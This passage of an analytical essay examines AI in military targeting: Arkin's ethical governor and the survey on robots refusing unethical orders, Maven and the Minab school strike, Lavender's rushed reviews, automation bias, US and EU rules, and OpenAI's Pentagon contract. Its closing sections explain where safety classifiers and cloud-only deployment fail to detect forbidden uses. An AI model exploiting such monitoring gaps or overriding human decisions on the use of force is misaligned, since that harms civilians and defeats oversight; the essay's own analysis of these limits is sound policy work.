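Some people can also change or override the rules. Each rule in the design has a setting that can switch it off. Changing the permanent rules, which encode the laws of war, requires permission from two people, while the rules of engagement can change with each mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes another component, the responsibility advisor, which is meant to make clear who is responsible for deploying the robot. It also handles requests to override the governor.

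People disagree about whether humans should have the last word. In an online survey for Arkin's project, 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was a well-educated American or western European man in his 20s or 30s with a positive attitude to robots, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. An operator who can override the governor can correct a mistaken refusal, but can also cause a harm that the governor would otherwise prevent.

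### Limits that tighten after a bad strike

Another component, the ethical adaptor, acts after an attack. If the observed damage is worse than the governor predicted, the adaptor adds points to a running total. Arkin and colleagues call this total "guilt", but state that it does not mean the robot feels anything. As the total rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. In their example, a robot that reaches 100 points can't use any weapon for the rest of the mission, but can still do reconnaissance.

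In that example, a bomb kills two civilians and damages a building, although the governor had predicted neither. With the published weights, the strike adds

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) ≈ 58 points.

The two deaths contribute only 2 of the 77 points inside the brackets. The other 75 are for civilian deaths and building damage beyond what the target's importance allowed. If the governor had correctly predicted and permitted the same harm, the strike would have added 1.5 points. The researchers call the weights arbitrary, so the exact numbers don't matter. But the design responds mainly to harm beyond what the mission allowed, and can do little when the mission itself allows too much harm.

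The multiplier of 0.75 also falls as the mission becomes more important. A high importance rating therefore raises the limit on civilian harm before a strike and weakens the response to unexpected harm afterwards.

### Can a robot tell who is a civilian?

Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, objects that robots can't reliably distinguish combatants from civilians. If he is right, the governor applies its rules to bad information. Arkin and colleagues concede much of this. They assume accurate identification in their design, which they acknowledge was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote.

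In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin replies that robots may eventually do better than people. They could combine information from more sensors, and anger or fear would not affect their decisions. They also don't need to protect themselves. A soldier who is unsure whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot to stay alive, while a robot can wait and look again.

The argument about self-protection is persuasive because, if the robot is wrong to hold fire, the army may lose a machine instead of a person. This advantage is smaller when human soldiers depend on the robot to protect them, because they may die if it wrongly holds fire.

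Arkin also argues that these weapons should be compared with human soldiers, not with perfection. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Angry respondents were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

These figures are good evidence that human restraint is unreliable, but they don't show that robots would be better at identifying civilians. A robot without anger would avoid revenge killings but could still mistake a wedding party for a column of fighters. Other robots in the army with the same software could then repeat the mistake.

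### Is the governor ethical at all?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias has questioned whether the governor should be called ethical. One reason for doubt is that it applies laws and military orders, which may permit morally wrong acts. The strike near the taxi satisfied every rule in the simulation, but many people would object to killing the occupants when a less destructive weapon was available.

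The force that uses the robot also writes the rules of engagement, so the governor will enforce loose rules if that force writes them. The laws of war are harder for a single commander to change, which is presumably why Arkin gave them stronger protection.

Arkin's writings suggest a reply, though they don't mention Matthias. Governments have agreed on the laws of war despite deep disagreements about ethics, so these laws offer a more practical standard than any philosopher's theory. Arkin and colleagues add that the laws already require a good deal of compassion towards civilians and the wounded. This is a reasonable defence of the choice of rules, but it supports calling the governor a legal compliance check, and a commander would be wrong to treat its approval as moral approval.

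### Predicting consequences and choosing between plans

Other researchers have put ethical checks at different points in the pipeline. Arkin surveys several of these designs in UNODA (2017), a publication of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs.

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield added an ethical layer to a robot's ordinary controller. The layer predicts and evaluates the consequences of the behaviours the controller proposes, and can suggest better alternatives. They tested it on two small humanoid robots, using a version of Isaac Asimov's laws on human safety, obedience and self-preservation.

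Arkin's governor also estimates damage before a strike, but its prohibitions apply to categories such as "cemetery" or "hospital". Predicting consequences could prevent harms that no category covers. If the taxi in the simulation had been moving, a good prediction might have shown it driving into the blast area. However, traffic in a war is much harder to model than two robots in a laboratory.

Louise Dennis and colleagues place the check at the choice stage. Their software agent compares its plans against ethical rules and selects the most ethical plan. They confirm that it does so using formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified. Their examples come from civil aviation, where an unmanned aircraft may run low on fuel or meet another aircraft flying erratically.

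An agent like this can act sensibly even when every option is bad, whereas a veto could only refuse them all. But the proof covers only the plans the agent has, so it would still hold if an earlier stage had left out a safer landing site.

Software from a team at the US Naval Postgraduate School tests an underwater vehicle's mission plan against ethical constraints before the vehicle leaves, then monitors the mission to catch violations before they occur. In one test, the vehicle had to complete a search while avoiding forbidden areas. Forbidden areas are much easier to define and check than civilian status.

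In 2017, Arkin judged that all of this work was early-stage basic research and that battlefield use was probably a decade or two away. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* warns that concentrating a robot's ethics in a few explicit rules may make it especially vulnerable to malicious changes. One proposed safeguard is to have the robot verify its rules with a secure server and disable the rules if verification fails. That may suit a robot that is harmless without its ethical rules, but an armed robot would have to disable its weapons as well.

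## What is left to decide when software has built the target list?

In Arkin's design, a robot proposes an attack and software makes the last check. In military decision-support systems, software helps propose the attack and a person makes the last check. The person can refuse any target, but earlier stages have already determined which sites are on the list and what information is recorded about them, and software may also have ranked the weapons.

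### Six phases of targeting

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes the joint targeting cycle, the process by which armed forces choose and attack targets. It has six phases, which need not happen in strict order:

| Phase | What people decide | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What the operation should achieve | Little so far, though war games may influence the goals |
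| Target development | Which sites or people are targets, and which come first | Find, classify, nominate and rank them |
| Capabilities analysis | Which kinds of strike would work | Suggest munitions and estimate harm to civilians |
| Force assignment | Which unit attacks | Rank the available aircraft and weapons |
| Mission execution | Whether to go ahead | Track the target |
| Assessment | Whether the attack worked | Help to judge the damage |

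Blanchard and Bruun contrast decision-support systems with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. Autonomous weapons act only during mission execution. If one mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it may attack immediately, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake harms nobody until a person acts on it. Decision support may still be less safe than this suggests, because it operates in more phases, and a system that ranks targets influences which of them an officer looks at.

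A setting can determine whether a person or the system decides to engage a target. The operator of a US Patriot missile system makes that decision in manual mode, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the target independently.

### Faster lists, or better ones?

Palantir builds Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship targeting software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how it works. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and put a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects one, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Large language models answer questions about the data and help develop courses of action. In the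 war with Iran, these covered attack routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

CSIS credits the software with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, ten times what was possible before. In earlier exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. CSIS argues that the software can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. These figures are good evidence of speed, but they don't measure how often the targets were correct.

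When software builds the target list, analysts could spend the time saved checking each target more closely, provided commanders don't demand too many more targets. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. Suppose a team has 100 hours for ten targets. On Cukor's figures, it analyses each target for 18 minutes. If software cuts the gathering to one hour per target, the team can analyse each of the ten for nine hours. But if commanders respond by asking for 90 targets, the gathering takes 90 hours, and the team has less than seven minutes to analyse each target, down from 18 before the software.

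### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school shared a block with buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy, which, as Just Security points out, are lawful military targets.

The school building had once belonged to the naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own entrance by 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The US target database still classified the building as a naval facility.

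An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

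The problem went well beyond one building. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) cite a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database. Internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but the analyst said that many records had gone years without review. The analyst also said that the agency had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that senior staff considered this acceptable.

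The target-development software displayed warnings to verify old data again. Sources cited by CNN said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

There was at least one more chance to notice the mistake. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has established publicly whether they asked for that comparison. It is also unclear whether the military used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

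The missile struck at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to an Iranian governor cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### What could the last approver have seen?

The reports don't reveal exactly what was on the approving commander's screen. They do show where each piece of evidence dropped out:

| Evidence | Stage where it was lost | Could the last approver have had it? |
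|---|---|---|
| The fence and separate entrance | Information: nobody updated the database entry | Yes, by comparing satellite images |
| The analyst's 2019 note | Information: the tool had no link to the database | Only by searching the other tool |
| The warnings about old data | Narrowing: commanders bypassed them | Yes, the software displayed them |
| Public information that a school was there | Information or final check: no sign that anyone used it | Yes, by searching for it |

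An approver who had only the database entry could not have told the school from a naval building. Semafor also says that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason for doubt. On this account, a more careful approver with the same information would have approved the strike too.

The warnings about old records complicate that account. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders knew that they were relying on old data and had the power to wait. They could have held back every site with an overdue review until somebody had compared recent images with older ones. Such a rule would probably have prevented the strike, even if nobody had suspected that a school was there.

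Checking each site would have meant extra work or a shorter list on the first day. If each comparison took 30 minutes, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 50 analysts. Buildings don't move, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so analysts could have done much of this work beforehand. The case for haste is stronger for a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone within the hour.

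ProPublica reported that the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dissolved its civilian-protection mission before the war, losing some of the people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. The team had worked on reducing civilian harm during operations and included a veteran targeter, but the reports don't show that it would have reviewed the Minab site.

### An unfinished inquiry

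*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported in March that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. An officer from outside US Central Command, which ran the operation, then led a formal investigation and submitted findings to the command in April. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that it was delayed because failures going back years had to be examined.

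On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump had said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. The account of the lost note and the bypassed warnings therefore rests mainly on journalists' sources, many of them anonymous, and a full official report could change it.

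The number of deaths is also uncertain. Woodcock and Dorsey give at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. In March, Bowman and colleagues reported at least 165 and The Philadelphia Inquirer at least 175. Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. The first three totals are minimums, so all four could be consistent. The breakdowns are harder to reconcile, because Woodcock and Dorsey report fewer children but more adults than Iranian state media do. In both, most of the dead were children.

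It is unclear whether AI played a part in the strike, and Central Command declined to say. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't establish that the school was among them. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but argue that it turned that intelligence into action faster and left fewer chances to verify it.

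Their argument is plausible, though the evidence for it at Minab is indirect. An unlinked tool, an old database and impatient commanders could have led to the same strike without AI. To show that AI made the difference, investigators would need to establish that without it, commanders would have put fewer sites on the first day's list and left the school off.

### Twenty seconds per target

The most detailed claims about how people review an AI-generated target list come from Israel's war in Gaza. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses reports that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. According to anonymous Israeli sources, automation raised the production of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. A team working around the clock on one target at a time would then have 14 minutes for each, instead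 of about a week.

One source said he or she spent much less time reviewing people whom a system called Lavender had marked as suspected militants, usually about 20 seconds each before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to the reports, about 10% of Lavender's identifications were mistakes, and some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

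If these reports are accurate, the check could have caught only a small share of the errors, because a man marked wrongly would pass it as easily as a man marked correctly. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and those 100 include ten women. A reviewer who rejects only the ten women approves 990 people, 90 of whom were marked wrongly, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

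The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decision on targets and that these decisions comply with the law of armed conflict. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes the military's written procedures, which limit AI systems to the early, intelligence-gathering stage of the targeting process. In later stages, staff corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers review the facts and the lawfulness of the attack.

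The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because one describes procedures and the other what some staff say they did. A procedure can require a human review without specifying how long it should take. But a few anonymous sources can't show how typical 20-second reviews were, or how much checking other people did before or after. Records of review times and refusals would help settle this.

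Superiors can also influence the result before any review begins. One source said the military judged staff by how many targets they generated. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* mentions a separate report that Israel raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. A reviewer who applied the new limit correctly would have to approve strikes that the old limit would have stopped. Dorsey warns that software may reduce the legal test of proportionality to comparing expected deaths with such a number. The law requires a commander to weigh the particular attack, which can fail the test even if expected deaths are below the limit.

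### Is approval the same as control?

In debates about autonomous weapons, many lawyers and ethicists call for "meaningful human control", which means that people exercise real judgement over the use of force. Decision-support software seems to meet this demand by design, since its advice has no effect until a person acts on it.

Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their case study is the reported Israeli practice. Dorsey explains elsewhere that people tend to dismiss errors in these systems as harmless because they assume somebody will correct them later. The later check then has to catch errors that nobody tried hard to prevent.

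Amoroso and colleagues extend the demand for meaningful control to decision-support systems, and focus on time. In some decisions, time is unavoidably short. A nuclear missile, for example, usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. An AI system that detects launches faster would give leaders more time to think only if confirming that the alarm was real took less time than the system saved. If the system saves five minutes and checking its output takes eight, leaders have three minutes less than before.

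In Gaza, if the reports are accurate, commanders created the shortage by expecting people to keep up with the software. This kind of shortage is easier to fix, because a commander can ask for fewer targets or assign more reviewers. The first day's strikes in Iran may be similar, if commanders bypassed the warnings to fill a list.

Amoroso and colleagues give several reasons why a hurried reviewer tends to agree with the machine. People often judge by the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. Their judgements also tend to stay close to a starting point, which here is the machine's suggestion. Finally, reviewers have a personal reason to approve, because they will probably be blamed if they wrongly override the system but can blame the software if they accept a bad recommendation.

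Experiments have demonstrated automation bias in aviation and other work under time pressure, but the military evidence is weaker. Amoroso and colleagues mention friendly-fire incidents in the first Iraq war that followed false detections of enemy jets by automated systems, but call this evidence anecdotal. Their explanation of what happened in Gaza is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it on targeting staff, and cockpit experiments can't show how often intelligence officers accept bad targets.

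They recommend designing systems around the human user, setting clear responsibilities within the chain of command, and training people to resist automation bias. They would prefer a treaty to require these measures, and otherwise want armed forces to write them into their manuals. Training can't do much about the pace of targeting, however. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 an hour. At 1,000 an hour, even 20-second reviews would keep about six people busy without a break, and 30-minute reviews would need 500 people working at once.

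Woodcock and Dorsey defend what they call friction, the delays in which people verify facts and express doubts. They also worry that a fast pace will change the legal standard. Under the law, commanders must act as a reasonable commander would and take every "feasible" precaution. If hasty approval becomes normal, courts and armed forces may come to regard it as reasonable and treat the resulting deaths as honest mistakes.

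Slower approval would not have been enough at Minab, though. A commander who spent an hour on the database entry would still have seen the site listed as a naval facility. Delay helps only if someone uses it to get new evidence, and software may be able to get some of that faster than people can.

### Finding civilians before the strike

Palantir makes the Collateral Concern Check Framework, which Air & Space Forces Magazine described in 2025. It searches for places where civilians may gather, such as schools and hospitals, within a distance of a proposed target that commanders can set. The search always includes the No Strike List, a worldwide list of protected civilian sites. Commanders can add other sources and require several checks during the targeting process. Other Palantir software looks for civilians in photographs, videos and aid workers' reports, which people rarely have time to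 read during a fast operation.

A search like this around the naval buildings in Minab would have flagged the school even if nobody had doubted the old classification, provided that one of the chosen sources listed it. Targeting experts suggested a similar check to the Los Angeles Times, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. That would probably have worked in Minab, since a fair amount of public information placed a school at the site. It would be less reliable for a school that opened last month or a family sheltering in a warehouse.

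The No Strike List can also be out of date, so a search that relies on it alone could repeat the mistake in the target database. A commander who bypasses a warning about old data could also bypass a warning about a school, although the second is much harder to dismiss. If a flag automatically removes a site from the target list until a person has examined new images, the site will stay off the list when staff are too busy to check.

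Strict checks also have drawbacks. David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told the magazine that planners in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria. He also said that restrictive rules had once led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. Deptula considers the new tools very useful for campaigns like those, but not for a war with China, where there might be tens of thousands of targets a day. He argued that the most important targets in such a war would be in deep bunkers away from civilians. Minab, where the naval base had a school next door, is a reason to be cautious about extending that argument to other large wars.

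Evidence that AI has reduced civilian deaths is still lacking. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of Maven's image-recognition software in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This doesn't prove that the software caused the increase, since the number of strikes that used it is secret and other things may have changed at the same time.

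Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the software added a target that people had missed. During the 2019 US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the only survivor, the people inside were three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. He lost his right arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. A person made the final decision, but probably would not have considered the vehicle if the software had not detected it.

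## At which stage do laws and contracts place the check?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, sets rules for weapons that can act to some degree by themselves. Its 2023 version did not cover the stage at which the military lost track of the school at Minab, because that failure was in an outdated database of buildings. Other laws and contracts have similar gaps because each applies only to particular stages of a decision.

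### Selecting a target from somebody else's list

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. If an operator selects the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software found and ranked the possible targets. An operator who approves the only target on the screen has still made the selection. The directive therefore regulates the last stages of an attack and does not cover planning software that only recommends targets.

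Even for autonomous weapons, the directive requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never had a clear definition. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, corrects a US colonel who thought it did. When the revision came out in 2023, a Pentagon official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

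The directive sets stricter requirements before a weapon reaches the battlefield. According to Breaking Defense, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary can also waive either review for an urgent military need. Reviewers can still insist on a different design, which an officer in the middle of an attack cannot do, but they approve a type of weapon years before anyone knows where a unit will aim it.

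Some of the conditions that laws and contracts enforce are early limits. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) credits the directive with keeping the weapons it covers within geographical bounds and ensuring that people can terminate their use. A well-chosen geographical bound works even if the weapon can't recognise civilians.

### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

Gallego wrote because President Trump had ordered a quick revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and called for an annual review. The memorandum called for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but not for extending the directive to software that builds target lists. An update could therefore satisfy the order without adding any restriction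 at that stage.

Gallego was concerned that a rushed update might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The definitions also matter outside the Pentagon, since they featured in its dispute with an AI company in February.

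New wording will achieve little if weapons programmes don't follow it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects, some of them weapons, don't always closely follow its own guidelines. The surveyed projects included target-recognition software.

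### What the two defence bills would add

In May 2026, a House subcommittee drafted a broader requirement. Its draft of Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require Pentagon policy to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. It lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (choosing munitions) and engagement recommendation. The rules would then apply from about the second phase of the targeting cycle instead of the fifth.

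Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He pointed out that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work. Software may account for the same factors, but nobody can easily see how it reached its recommendation. If Clark is right, the older process contained late checks that no rule required, and automation removed them without anyone deciding that it should. Formal rules for planning software would partly replace the checking that a large staff used to provide.

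The section is weaker than its scope suggests, because it lists topics for rules but lets the Pentagon decide their content. The requirements for approval must be "appropriate and operationally responsive", and those for human intervention must be "realistic and combat-effective". The Pentagon would have a year to write the policy and could keep using its current systems in the meantime. Every six months until the end of 2032, it would have to report to Congress which systems it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

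One of the topics is how to field a system quickly after a material change to its software, models, data or operational context. This is close to the problem at Minab but may not cover it, because the school's record had not changed. A limit on the age of target records would fit the case better.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its draft, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. These are all late checks, and they don't help an operator who has no reason to suspect a mistake.

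Another requirement, that systems keep records of the data and logic they used to select a target, could help more. If the approving officer could see these records, they would supply evidence that a database entry lacks, such as the fact that a classification rested on a ten-year-old image. Records that stay in an archive will help only investigators. The draft would also set up a central collection of failures and near misses, which could reveal patterns that no single approval shows.

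The Senate draft also shows why the choice of stage matters. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing targets, a use Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill. Under the committee's version, a president would have to decide whether to launch, but software could have drawn up the options.

Neither bill was law by the end of July 2026, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version on 14 July in protest at the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill to it before sending it to the Senate (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

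Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act, which is already law, gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. This oversight is a check on policy and comes too early or too late to stop a particular strike.

### Before the purchase and before the attack

International law places its checks at two widely separated points, both set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting war victims. The United States has never ratified the treaty, but it reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy and accepts a duty to take feasible precautions in attack.

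Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This can be a powerful early limit, because commanders never get a weapon that fails the review. But a weapon that is lawful in general can still hit a school. It is also unsettled whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. If it doesn't, a state could buy it without an Article 36 review.

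Article 57 applies to each attack. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from any attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

Under Directive 3000.09, the important question is who selects the target at the end. Article 57 includes the word "plan", so its duty to verify also falls on the people who prepare the attack. It could cover a senior officer who bypassed a warning about old data, even if somebody else gave the final approval. It is less clear how the duty applies to an engineer who designed the database years earlier and never planned an attack.

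Article 57 also requires an attacker choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage to pick the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. A commander can obey this rule only if the safer objective is among the options considered. Suppose destroying either of two bridges would stop an enemy convoy, and software recommends only the one beside a village because that bridge is closer to the available aircraft. The commander would need to think of the other bridge or ask what the software had left out.

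### Design first, oversight second

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to ranking early limits above late checks. It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover target lists. It covers "high-risk" civilian uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses creditworthiness.

Article 9 requires the providers of these systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as this is technically feasible. For risks they can't eliminate, they must add suitable controls, and they must give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. A provider therefore can't use a warning in the manual to replace a design change it could have made.

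Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system's design to let the people overseeing it in use understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. In most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The second confirmation adds little if both people compare the same blurred photographs.

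In the earlier hiring example, an overseer at the hiring stage with all the powers in Article 14 couldn't hire the 60 capable applicants whom the résumé stage removed. Article 9 could help those applicants, because it requires the provider to look for risks to fundamental rights while developing the résumé software. But it gives the provider considerable discretion over what is feasible and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

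Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### OpenAI's three layers

A supplier can also set limits by contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes a February 2026 deal to provide AI for classified work. OpenAI set three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

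OpenAI argues that these limits are firmer than those in earlier agreements because they don't rely on the contract's terms alone. The models run only in the cloud, on systems where OpenAI controls the safeguards, and not on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, and staff with security clearances work with the government. If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. The company says other laboratories have reduced their technical safeguards in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

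The published terms are narrower than the red lines. They allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this ban may apply in few cases. The system also may not take over other high-stakes decisions if the same authorities require a human to approve them.

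In response to the worry that the government might loosen its policies, OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed it. The clause on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control, as published, has no date. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the contract preserves a version of the directive that permits autonomous weapons after review.

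The terms also allow AI in most of the targeting process. A model may read intelligence reports, nominate sites and rank them, as long as the law permits it and a person makes any decision that requires a human. An officer who approves each recommendation after 20 seconds would satisfy the wording.

### What the model can't know

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attacked the arrangement in a memo to staff that leaked in March 2026, objecting that a model doesn't have information about whether a human is in the loop or where the data it is analysing came from. Anthropic had just failed to reach its own agreement with the Pentagon, so Amodei was a competitor in the middle of a dispute, and he later apologised for the memo's tone. His technical point is still largely correct.

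The answer to the request "Choose the most urgent target on this list and return its coordinates" might appear on an officer's screen or go straight to a weapon's guidance system. The exchange contains the same words in both cases, so a classifier that reads only the exchange can't distinguish them. Anthropic's own cybersecurity filters also have this identical-records problem.

A classifier may also lack the facts it needs to apply a contract's limits on surveillance. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added terms that forbid deliberate tracking of US persons, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. A spreadsheet of phone locations may not show whose phones they are or who sold the data. The terms also cover only intentional surveillance, and a classifier can't observe intent unless the user states it.

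Classifiers could still catch some violations, particularly careless ones:

| Forbidden use | What a classifier might catch | What the text may not show | What could secure the limit better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | A request to follow a named American | Whose data it is and how the government got it | Control over which databases the model can read |
| Directing autonomous weapons | Commands to steer and fire a drone | Whether a person acts on the answer or a machine does | No connection from the model to a weapon's controls |
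| Automated high-stakes decisions | A request for a "social credit" score | Whether anybody reviews the score | Terms that require a review, with regular audits |
| Use by the NSA under this contract | A user who names the agency | Which agency an unnamed user works for | Accounts only for approved offices |

The last row concerns another promise from March, that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. This limit is among the easiest to enforce because it depends on who can log in, not on what they write. An approved office could still pass results to the NSA, and only the terms could forbid that.

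Cloud-only deployment is OpenAI's best answer to Amodei on weapons because it doesn't require a classifier to recognise anything. A drone that must keep fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio can't depend on a model in a data centre. OpenAI goes further and says that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, so its contract could not permit them. That claim is too strong, because a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle send images to the cloud and act on the reply, if somebody built the link. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to control or inspect what receives the model's answers. Cloud-only deployment also doesn't limit target development, which takes place in offices with good connections.

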